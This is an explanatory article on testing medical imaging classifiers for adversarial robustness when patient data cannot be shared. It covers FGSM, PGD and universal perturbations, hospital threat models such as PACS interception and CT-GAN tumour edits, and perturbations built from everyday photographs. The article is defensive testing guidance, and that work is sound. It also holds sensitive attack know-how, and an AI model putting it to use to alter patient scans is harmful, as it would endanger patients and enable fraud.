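# Adversarial robustness testing of medical imaging AI when patient data cannot be shared

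## Medical image classifiers and the perturbations that fool them

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. These networks have a well-documented weakness to small changes in the image, often too small to see, that make them return a wrong label. Someone who can compute how the output depends on each pixel can work out such a change. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness testing measures how often a classifier mislabels images changed in this way. Security and privacy rules usually keep patient images inside the hospital,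 an obstacle to testing that hardly exists for everyday photographs.

### How the classifiers are made

Labelled medical images are scarce, so developers rarely train a large network from scratch. They start with one already trained to classify ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and then train it further on a much smaller medical dataset. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and the whole procedure is called transfer learning.

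Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, followed the usual procedure. They took seven published network designs with ImageNet weights, including Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16, and replaced the last layer of each with a new one that had one output per diagnosis. They resized every image to 299 × 299 pixels and adjusted all the weights over 50 passes through the medical training images. Their three tasks, which recur throughout research on this subject, were to classify skin lesion photographs, chest X-rays, and cross-sectional scans of the retina made by optical coherence tomography (OCT).

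| Task | Classes | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy, Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7, including melanoma and the common mole | 7,000 | 3,015 | 87.7% |
| Retinal OCT | 4 (three disease findings, normal) | 7,840 | 3,360 | 95.5% |
| Chest X-ray | 2 (pneumonia, no pneumonia) | 1,800 | 540 | 97.6% |

The accuracy on skin images looks less impressive given that moles account for 2,016 of the 3,015 test images. A program that labeled every image "mole" would score 67%. Hirano and colleagues balanced the other two sets by class. All three collections are public, so experiments on them can only simulate secrecy, because the researchers have the medical images and choose not to use them when acting as the attacker.

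### How large a change is

"Small" needs a number, and two are in common use. Write δ for the perturbation, a list of changes δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ with one entry per pixel (or three per pixel in a colour image). The L∞ norm is the largest single change, and the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole list:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

A 299 × 299 greyscale image has 89,401 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel changes by 0.01, the L∞ norm of the change is 0.01 and the L2 norm is 0.01 × √89,401 = 2.99. An L2 limit of 2.99 would also allow eight pixels to flip from black to white, which would exceed an L∞ limit of 0.01. The two norms therefore allow different attacks, so a test result under one does not apply to the other.

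The perturbation budget, written as ε or ξ, is the largest size a perturbation may have. Its value can be interpreted only if the pixel scale is known. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files and allows an L∞ norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000. Each limit is 4% of the average image norm, which is about 250 for L∞ and 50,000 for L2. Hirano and colleagues state the budget as a percentage, ζ, of the average image norm. Their skin images have an average L2 norm of 85,662, so a ζ of 4% permits a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 3,426. If spread evenly over the 268,203 colour values of an image, this perturbation changes each value by between 6 and 7 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

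Whether a doctor would notice a perturbation depends on the kind of image, so its norm is only a convenient proxy for visibility. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues compared perturbed and original images side by side in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020). With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.02, the changes were subtle but visible on radiology images and almost invisible on eye and pathology images. The researchers judged visibility themselves, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts, which they did not run.

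### Why tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that a change of one part in a hundred should matter to a classifier at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can increase the score most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight. No contributions cancel, so the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight.

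In the same 89,401-pixel image, with an average absolute weight of 0.001 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, each pixel contributes about 0.00001, and together they move the score by 0.01 × 0.001 × 89,401 ≈ 0.89. In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, that shift raises the predicted probability of disease from 40% to 62%. The effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at 0.01. In an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the same per-pixel change and average weight would move the score by less than 0.01.

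Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. With equal absolute weights, the typical shift is about 0.003, some 300 times smaller than the attacker's. Careful experiments therefore include a random control, noise of the same norm as the perturbation, to separate the effect of the perturbation's direction from the effect of disturbing the image at all.

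Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a large budget, though people can still read the digits. Their further claim, that deep networks fail because they too behave almost linearly around each image, has weaker support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found that ordinary images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. The accumulation argument still holds for a linear model, but for a deep network it provides an intuition and a usable method of attack, not a full explanation.

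### Two standard attacks

That method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but it has a gradient. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights θ gives the correct class y of image x a lower probability. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens, and the software that trains networks can compute it in one backward pass. FGSM keeps only the signs and takes a single step of full size:

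x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong class, the attacker replaces y with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

One step follows the slope at the original image, and in a deep network the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

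Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Under an L∞ limit, the projection clips any pixel change larger than ε back to ε and keeps each pixel within the valid brightness range. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes a typical current set-up. The attack takes 20 steps of ε/4 each from a random starting point within the budget, with three restarts, and keeps the most damaging result for each image. A pixel can cross its whole permitted range in eight of these steps, which leaves further steps to correct early mistakes.

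A low failure rate under FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness, because its single step often misses perturbations that PGD finds. It is harder to know how much PGD itself misses. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from small images of digits and objects, so it supports using PGD with several restarts on a network that reads 299 × 299 scans, but does not guarantee that the conjecture holds there.

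Medical classifiers are vulnerable to attacks computed separately for each image. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) cites an experiment by Paschali and colleagues in which accuracy fell from above 87% on normal medical images to almost 0% on adversarial ones.

### One perturbation for most images

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a single fixed perturbation could work on nearly all images. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is an array v whose norm stays within the budget, ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and for which C(x + v) differs from C(x) for most images x, where C(x) is the class that the classifier returns. After computing v, an attacker can apply it with one addition per image and no further access to the model. In tests on six networks, UAPs with an L∞ norm of 10 changed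 the predicted class for 78% to 94% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs that had not been used to compute the perturbations.

That share is the fooling rate. Over a set of N images,

fooling rate = (number of images with C(x + v) ≠ C(x)) / N

The formula compares the classifier's answers with and without the perturbation, so it needs no diagnosis labels, which is useful in a hospital where nobody has time to label images for a test. However, it counts any change of answer, including a change from a wrong diagnosis to the right one. For skin lesions, Hirano and colleagues measured a fooling rate of 92.2% against Inception V3 at a ζ of 4%, compared with 14.1% for random noise of the same L2 norm.

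For a perturbation that aims at one class c, the measure is the targeted success rate:

targeted success rate = (number of images with C(x + v) = c) / N

The targeted success rate is above zero even without an attack, because some images belong to the target class and the classifier puts others there by mistake. In the experiments of Hirano and colleagues, this baseline was about 10% for melanoma, 25% for a given retinal class, 50% for either chest X-ray class and 65% for the common mole. A targeted success rate of 65% would therefore be a serious finding for melanoma, but for moles it would only match the baseline.

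### What the attacker holds

All the methods so far use gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attacker or tester who has the weights has white-box access, while one who can see at most the model's outputs for images they submit has black-box access. A black-box attacker can also build a perturbation on a substitute model whose weights they have, and it may transfer to the target model.

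Definitions of a white-box attack differ. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it by complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also requires knowledge of the training data, and calls an attack "gray-box" if the attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Someone who downloads a hospital's published classifier but never sees a patient image is therefore a white-box attacker by the first definition and a gray-box attacker by the second. The first definition suits medical imaging better, because institutions often share model weights so that they don't have to share patient images.

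### Images for building and images for measuring

Keeping training images private may not protect a medical classifier from an attacker who has its weights. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) built effective universal perturbations from everyday photographs. They doubted that secrecy would help against such an attacker because fine-tuning leaves a network close to its ImageNet original. As they explain, privacy was commonly expected to protect classifiers because attack methods generally require the training images or similar ones, and outsiders usually cannot get medical images. There is some support for this expectation when the attacker lacks the weights. Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations built on a substitute model were much less effective when the substitute and target had been trained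 on different data, although pretraining both on ImageNet could restore much of the effect.

They built each perturbation from 100,000 photographs with no medical content, then added it to the medical test images to measure the fooling rate. Measuring the fooling rate on photographs would not have shown what would happen to patients, because the chest X-ray classifiers label any image "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", even one that isn't an X-ray. They labeled about 80% of the photographs "pneumonia".

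FGSM and PGD compute each perturbation from the gradient at the image it will alter, so a tester who uses them has to run the attack where the patient images are. A universal perturbation is meant to work on many images, so the tester can build it elsewhere, from photographs or, with data-free methods, from no real images at all, and send it to the hospital as a file. Staff there can run the classifier on each stored scan with and without the perturbation and send back only the counts.

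Keeping patient data secret therefore hinders testers more than attackers. An attacker may need images to build a perturbation, but does not need to measure how often it works. A tester who wants to know how many patients' results would change has no substitute for real images from the clinic. Every method of testing under a ban on data sharing depends on separating the need for images to build perturbations from the need for images to measure their effect.

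## Deciding who could attack, and at which point in the clinical workflow

A tester can build many different perturbations against one classifier, but which ones matter depends on who might attack it in practice. A threat model is a written description of that attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. For a medical image classifier, it starts with the route an image takes through the hospital, because different people can change something at each stop.

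### From the scanner to the bill

A technician runs the X-ray machine or CT scanner from a workstation, typically a Windows PC. The workstation sends the image over the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), whose central server stores images and delivers them to doctors and programs. Images travel in DICOM format, which stores the pixels with the patient's name, study details and scanner settings. The classifier usually receives its copy from the PACS and returns an answer. A radiologist opens the image on another workstation and writes a report, which goes into the radiology information system (RIS), a database of orders and reports. Billing staff turn the diagnosis into a code, which determines what the insurer pays.

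| Point in the workflow | Who could make a change | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Image capture | Clinic staff | Physical access to the lens or detector |
| Scanner workstation | Technician, fake service engineer, intruder | A login, or malware on the PC |
| Hospital network | Insider, intruder | A device on the cable and readable traffic |
| PACS archive | Administrator, intruder | Server credentials or an unpatched flaw |
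| Classifier | Its operator or cloud host | Control of the software or its answers |
| Report | Radiologist, anyone with RIS access | RIS credentials |
| Billing | Provider, insurer | The codes they already handle |

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues tried one of these entry points with a hospital's permission. They waited at night until the cleaning staff opened the doors. In 30 seconds they connected a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, between a CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network, and hid it under a floor panel. Then they scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The hospital's system sent the images twice, once in plain text and once through an encryption protocol, but the researchers could read both. Within ten minutes they also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The PACS supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told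 them its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

An attacker who connects a device to that cable or controls the PACS server can access every scan, while malware on one radiologist's computer can access only the scans opened there.

Some archives also answer requests from anywhere on the internet. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Huq and Alves counted 3,627 such DICOM servers in November and December 2025. Five of them used the port reserved for encrypted traffic, and 99.56% accepted connections addressed to a default name. DICOM includes an upload command, so an outsider could in principle place an altered image on a badly configured server. But Huq and Alves did not probe the servers, and their count does not show how many would have accepted an upload. The security company Rapid7 found more than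 30 healthcare systems in the UK answering DICOM requests, but it warns that an answer does not necessarily mean full access to the archive.

The totals are uncertain, partly because some apparent servers are decoys set up to attract attackers. Huq and Alves tried to filter these out. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) treat measuring exposed DICOM services despite deception as a research problem of its own.

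Intruders get into healthcare providers' systems. The security company Forescout tracked 461 public ransomware claims and 300 claims of politically motivated attacks against healthcare providers between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026). Asia Today's *군, 115만명 의료정보 담긴 시스템 뚫렸다* (2026) reports that an unauthorised user could connect through an open port to the PACS of six South Korean military hospitals in late 2025. The system held images of 1.15 million people, and investigators had not confirmed whether any data left it. Vital Imaging, a chain of imaging centres, notified patients that someone had removed files from its network (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026).

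These accounts document theft, extortion and disruption, but none mentions an altered image. Mirsky and colleagues describe demonstrations by researchers, their own and one by the security company McAfee, but no criminal case. None of these sources reports a real attack in which someone perturbed patient images to change a clinical classifier's answer, though that is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful perturbation produces a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary error, and a hospital that suspected tampering would often have nothing to check the image against. DICOM files can carry digital signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS that used them.

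### Who would gain

People with access also need a motive to attack. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that money provides one, and they repeated the argument in *Science* the following year. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Payment depends on diagnosis codes, which some providers inflate, so insurers often demand a specific test result as proof before they pay. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start asking for a classifier's confirmation as well, which would let anyone able to change the classifier's output influence the payment.

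Three parties could profit:

- A provider paid per procedure gains from positive findings. Finlayson and colleagues point to a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer ran a classifier on every skin image to stop such fraud, a dermatologist could perturb the images so that the classifier confirmed the need for surgery.
- An insurer gains from negative findings. Where official rules oblige it to cover surgery for every confirmed case of an eye disease, it could perturb mildly positive images and so pay for fewer operations.
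- The sponsor of a drug trial gains if tumours appear to shrink. One estimate put the median revenue of a new cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval, and regulators increasingly accept measurements from images as evidence that a drug works.

*Jekyll* (2021), a paper on attacks with generated medical images, starts from the same opposed incentives of hospitals and insurers. These motives are plausible because both sides already act on them by other means. The prediction that they will act on them by attacking classifiers is weaker. Finlayson and colleagues headed their cases "Hypothetical examples", and each case requires a classifier whose output decides a payment or an approval. A tester can find out whether a particular classifier is used that way.

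They also showed that the attack was technically feasible. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0% when they computed the perturbations using the model's own weights, and to 15.1% when they used a separately trained model with the same architecture.

### Why not simply fake the report?

One objection is that none of these people needs an adversarial perturbation. Someone who can overwrite an image file can replace it with a diseased image from another patient, and someone with access to the records can write a false report.

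Finlayson and colleagues explain why a fraudster might perturb a patient's image instead of swapping in someone else's. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could catch a fraudster who kept reusing other people's images by comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones and with everything previously submitted. A perturbed image would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient.

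The dermatology case shows why an attacker might perturb an image instead of simply filing a false report. The insurer does not trust the dermatologist's report, so it runs a classifier on the image to confirm it. A false report alone would therefore achieve nothing, and the dermatologist supplies the image but cannot change the classifier's answer directly. A trial sponsor would be in the same position if the regulator ran the classifier. The dermatologist could also perturb only images of borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway, so that a human reviewer could not confidently say the classifier was wrong.

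The objection still holds for an intruder who controls the hospital's records and for a company that runs the classifier, because either could change the answer directly. Perturbations are a realistic threat mainly where one party can alter the image and another produces the answer.

### Editing what the image shows

The fraudster can also edit disease into or out of the scan. The edited scan still belongs to the right patient, so the identity check does not stop it.

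Mirsky and colleagues built the CT-GAN software for this purpose. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. The software cuts a small cube out of a CT scan, blanks its centre, uses the network to fill the gap with tissue with or without a tumour, and pastes the cube back. The researchers trained it on 888 free public scans. Training each of its two versions took 26 hours on one graphics card.

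Three radiologists then read 80 complete scans without knowing that any had been altered. The researchers had inserted cancer into 30 scans and removed it from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with inserted cancer and found none in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with cancer removed. A prize-winning lung cancer screening model reported cancer in all 30 scans with insertions and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removals, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it claims that the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered. The radiologists were then warned about the attack and read 20 scans. The paper's results section reports that insertions still succeeded 70% of the time and removals 90%, but its introduction gives 60% and 87%.

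Such edits take skill. When the researchers used a simple automatic method to paste ready-made tumours into scans, one of the same radiologists identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran a comparable experiment on mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They call their images adversarial, but these are also GAN edits that add or remove cancerous tissue, so the study provides little evidence about small perturbations. The edits reversed the classifier's answer on 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly. Removing cancerous tissue worked far more often (42 of 44 images) than adding it (209 of 319).

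Five breast-imaging radiologists judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real. They caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and longer experience did not help. After training on 100 pairs of real and fake images, two radiologists caught more fakes, but one of them also recognised fewer of the genuine images. The least experienced radiologist's detection rate fell from 44% to 27%.

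Fakes no longer require a specialised program. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (*Radiology*, March 2026), Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists on 264 X-rays, half of them generated. The fakes in one set of 154 X-rays came from ChatGPT, and those in a second set of 110 chest X-rays came from RoentGen, a program made for the purpose. The radiologists first assessed the ChatGPT set without knowing the study's aim. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated.

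Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they told real from fake with a mean accuracy of 75% on the ChatGPT set and 70% on the RoentGen set, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that publishes the journal, reports that individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. The fakes tended to have overly smooth bones and overly symmetrical lungs. Newer generators may produce more convincing fakes. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a reader study on images from two later models.

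A wholly generated X-ray does not show the patient's own anatomy, so it would face the same identity check as a swapped image. Comparing edits with perturbations is more useful to a tester. An edit can deceive the doctor as well as the classifier, whereas a perturbation leaves the visible disease where it was. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may catch a perturbation easily because the classifier's answer will not match the image. That is reasonable if the expert reads the image independently, but there is no such protection if nobody reads it. By April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved a diagnostic algorithm for use without a clinician's input. These experiments do not measure how often doctors would notice in practice, because none of the three reader studies showed them a perturbed image together with the classifier's wrong answer.

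The two attacks also need different tests. If someone has edited a tumour into a scan, a classifier that reports a tumour has read the scan correctly, so making it more robust would not help. The hospital has to protect the image itself, for example with signatures. A robustness test covers attacks in which the image still shows the patient's true condition but the classifier gets it wrong.

### Attackers who can add but not compute

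An attacker who has compromised a cable or a gateway may have neither the model nor the processing power there to run PGD on each image. Mirsky and colleagues note that many PACS have no direct internet connection and that a radiologist may read a scan immediately after the scanner produces it, so malware on the image path has to work immediately and without outside help.

A universal perturbation fits these limits because the attacker can compute it in advance and install it as a file. The compromised device then only has to add it to each image, and needs no information about the patient. For a 299 × 299 greyscale input at one byte per pixel, the file is about 89 kilobytes. CT-GAN can also run unattended, but its generator has 162.6 million parameters, or about 650 megabytes at four bytes each, and CT-GAN must first find a suitable place in the scan.

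An attack can be prepared before the image exists. Finlayson and colleagues built adversarial patches, conspicuous sticker-like patterns that work on almost any image, and suggested that an eye doctor could attach one to the camera lens. The model would then classify every photograph as diseased without anyone altering a file. On chest X-rays, a digitally added patch lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 0% when the attacker had access to the model's weights and to 9.7% without it, while a patch cut from an ordinary X-ray left accuracy at 92.1%. A patch is far too visible to meet a small perturbation budget, so it belongs in a threat model only where no person looks at the images.

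In exchange for this simplicity the attacker gives up selectivity, because a universal perturbation usually pushes healthy and diseased images alike towards one class.

### A worked example: chest X-ray triage in the cloud

Suppose a hospital sends its chest X-rays from the PACS to a cloud service, which marks each one "urgent" or "not urgent". Radiologists read every image, starting with those marked urgent. An intruder has put a device on the cable between the X-ray machine and the PACS, as Mirsky and colleagues did with a CT scanner. The service's answers return over a separate connection that the intruder cannot reach.

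| Element | Assumption | What the test should do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make urgent cases wait | Target the class "not urgent" |
| Knowledge | Network design known, weights secret | Build on a substitute model, then repeat with the real weights |
| Access | Can add one fixed array to every image; cannot change the answer | Use a universal perturbation, added before any processing |
| Budget | Radiologists must not notice it | Try several sizes and check visibility |
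| Human review | A radiologist reads everything eventually | Count lost urgent flags and estimate the delay |

The attacker's goal determines what the test should count. Suppose the service normally marks 100 of 1,000 X-rays urgent, and the perturbation changes all 100 of those answers to "not urgent" and no others. The fooling rate is only 10%, and the targeted success rate is 100% but was already 90% without an attack, so both figures understate a complete failure of triage. The test should report the share of urgent flags that disappeared, here 100 out of 100, which staff can count without diagnosis labels. If experts have labelled some images, the tester can also count how many true emergencies lost their flag.

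When a radiologist reads every image, a perturbation that makes an urgent X-ray look "not urgent" only delays the reading. The hospital can estimate this delay from its queue. If 60 images are waiting and the radiologist reads 20 an hour, an urgent X-ray at the back waits three hours instead of a few minutes. If the hospital later lets the service close "not urgent" cases without a reading, the same perturbation causes missed diagnoses, and the hospital has to revise the threat model even though the classifier has not changed.

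The intruder lacks the weights, so the most realistic perturbation comes from a substitute model. Finlayson and colleagues expected the designs of most medical classifiers to be public, so the substitute can reasonably use the same architecture. The tester should still repeat the measurement with a perturbation built from the real weights, because an employee could leak them and because little effect from one substitute's perturbation may only mean that the substitute was a poor match. The vendor can build the perturbation from the real weights and send the file to the hospital, so the weights stay with the vendor and the patient images stay at the hospital. The test should include attacks that learn from the service's answers only if an outsider could submit images to the service.

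The point where the perturbation enters the workflow matters as much as how the attacker built it. A chest X-ray may measure 2,000 × 3,000 pixels, and a service that shrinks it to 299 × 299 reduces its sides by factors of roughly 7 and 10. Shrinking would mostly average out a fine pattern added at full size, so the intruder has to enlarge the perturbation to the size of the X-ray before adding it. The tester should do the same and send the result through the real processing steps. Adding the perturbation directly to the classifier's input would test an attacker with better access than this one.

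Because the device sits ahead of the archive, radiologists will see the perturbed copy. Bortsova and colleagues could see changes at ε = 0.02, so the tester should include smaller values of ε on the same pixel scale, and ask radiologists whether anything looks wrong without telling them which images are perturbed.

A different attacker would require different tests. For example, a clinic that earns money from follow-up scans might upload its own X-rays to an insurer's classifier. It wants positive results, can spend hours on each image, and can choose borderline cases that a reviewer would not question. To simulate this attacker, the tester should run PGD on each image inside the hospital, using a substitute model and "disease" as the target.

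## Building a universal perturbation from everyday photographs

Someone who has downloaded a hospital's classifier can compute its gradients but has no scans to compute them on. The standard algorithm for universal perturbations can use photographs instead, because it works with the model's weights and any large set of images that the model will sort into its classes.

### The algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbations by adding up small perturbations, one image at a time. The attacker or tester chooses a set of images X, a norm, a budget ξ and a step size ε, and then proceeds as follows:

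1. Set the perturbation v to zero.
2. Take the next image x from X, in random order, and add v to it.
3. If the classifier already gives x + v a different class from x, go on to the next image.
4. Otherwise compute a small extra perturbation Δ that pushes x + v towards another class.
5. If x + v + Δ does get another class, replace v with v + Δ and project the result back into the budget. If it does not, discard Δ.
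6. After a full pass through X, measure the fooling rate on X. Stop if it is high enough or if the number of passes has reached a set limit. Otherwise begin another pass.

For step 4, the original algorithm uses DeepFool, a method that looks for the shortest move across the nearest class boundary. Hirano and colleagues replaced it with an FGSM step, because DeepFool is slower and cannot aim at a chosen class. Under an L∞ budget this is the usual sign step. Under an L2 budget, the step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and scales the whole to length ε:

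Δ = ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

The loss L can use the class that the classifier currently returns, so nobody has to label the images.

The projection works as in PGD, except that under an L2 budget it shrinks every entry by the same proportion instead of clipping the largest ones. If the budget is 1,630 and v has length 1,700, every entry shrinks by about 4%.

Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, adapted the loop to aim at a chosen class y. Their version skips images that the classifier already puts in y. For the others it takes a step that lowers the loss for y,

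Δ = −ε · ∇ₓL(x + v, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x + v, y)‖₂

and keeps the step only if the image then lands in y. They tried it on three ImageNet classifiers with "golf ball", "broccoli" and "stone wall" as targets. At a ζ of 8%, between 59% and 91% of new photographs landed in the target class, compared with less than 1% for random noise. The perturbations even seemed to contain the outlines of the target objects.

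A step that works for one image could undo progress on another. The method still succeeds because similar directions lead across a class boundary for many images. The steps add up in those directions and partly cancel in other directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations pushed most photographs into a few dominant classes. They hypothesized that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

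The perturbation also depends on the order in which the photographs are processed. Five random orders of the same photographs produced five distinct perturbations for the GoogLeNet network. The normalised inner product of any two, which would be 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.1. A tester should therefore build several perturbations from different orders, since a single weak result may be due to an unlucky order.

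The algorithm can work with few images. A perturbation built from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed GoogLeNet's classification of more than 30% of new photographs. One built from 10,000 changed 78.9%.

### The budget in grey levels

A budget stated as a percentage of the average image norm is hard to picture. For an L2 budget, dividing ξ by the square root of the number of pixel values n gives the root-mean-square change per value:

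typical change = ξ / √n

The chest X-rays used by Hirano and colleagues have an average L2 norm of 40,738, so a ζ of 4% permits a perturbation with a norm of up to about 1,630. For a 299 × 299 greyscale image, dividing by √n = 299 gives a root-mean-square change of about 5.45 grey levels per pixel. Some pixels may change by much more than that if others change by less.

| Images | Norm | ζ | Average image norm | Budget ξ | Change per pixel value |
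|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | L2 | 4% | 40,738 | 1,630 | 5.45 levels, root mean square |
| Skin (colour) | L2 | 4% | 85,662 | 3,426 | 6.6 levels, root mean square |
| Retinal OCT, 2021 study | L2 | 6% | 15,077 | 905 | 3.0 levels, root mean square |
| Retinal OCT, 2022 study | L∞ | 8% | 253 | 20 | 20 levels at most |

OCT scans are mostly dark, so 6% of their norm is a smaller change than 4% of a chest X-ray's. The limits in the last two rows differ far more than their percentages do. If every pixel changed by the full 20 levels that the 2022 budget allows, the perturbation would have an L2 norm of about 6,050, which is nearly seven times the 2021 limit and 40% of the average norm of an OCT scan.

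### Results with medical images

Hirano and colleagues first measured how well the algorithm works when the attacker has the medical training images. They ran it over those images up to 15 times and tested the resulting perturbations on separate test images.

| Task | ζ (L2) | Fooling rate, Inception V3 | Random control | Range over seven network designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 4% | 92.2% | 14.1% | 87.6–94.5% |
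| Retinal OCT | 6% | 70.2% | 1.0% | 50.3–72.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 4% | 81.7% | 2.4% | 49.3–81.7% |

The two lowest chest X-ray figures are for VGG16 and VGG19, which have closely related designs. The perturbation made VGG16 classify most images as "pneumonia" and VGG19 classify most as "no pneumonia". Because the test set was balanced, this changed the answer for only about half of the images in each case. On Inception V3, the perturbation mostly swapped the two answers.

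Targeted perturbations worked at half the budget on two of the tasks. At a ζ of 2%, Inception V3 classified 94.4% of skin images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% under random noise, and 93.3% of chest X-rays were classified as pneumonia, compared with 47.2%. An attacker with all the right images can still fail against a particular network and target. VGG16 classified only 40.4% of skin images as melanoma. With a ζ of 6% on the retinal scans, the VGG and DenseNet networks classified only 32% to 42% as normal, while the other three designs classified about 85% as normal.

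### Photographs in place of patients

Minagi and colleagues used the same algorithm and fine-tuned classifiers but replaced the medical images with 100,000 photographs. They chose these at random from either ImageNet, the dataset used to pretrain the networks, or Open Images, another public collection. For the greyscale tasks, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

The photograph attack made a single pass through its images. The 2021 attack on skin images made up to 15 passes through 7,000 images, or 105,000 visits, so the two attacks had about the same number of chances to improve the perturbation. The 2021 attack on chest X-rays used only 1,800 training images, so the photograph attack had nearly four times as many chances.

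The attack required white-box access. Minagi and colleagues consider this realistic because developers openly publish some medical classifiers, such as COVID-Net, which detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

These are the approximate fooling rates on the medical test images:

| Task | Budget | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | ζ = 4%, L2 | 80% | 70% | 30–50% |
| Retinal OCT | ζ = 8%, L∞ | 40–60% | 60–70% | 60–70% |
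| Chest X-ray | ζ = 4%, L2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All these rates were well above the random controls. On Inception V3, using photographs lowered the attack's success rate by about 12 percentage points on skin images and 32 on chest X-rays, compared with the 2021 results at the same budget. A photograph-based perturbation therefore gives testers a lower bound on the classifier's weakness. If it changes 50% of the classifier's answers, an attacker with similar medical images might change 80%.

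Whether the networks had been trained on the photographs made little difference, so any large public collection would probably work. The largest gap between the two collections was on retinal scans with Inception V3, where the fooling rate was about 60% with ImageNet photographs and about 40% with Open Images.

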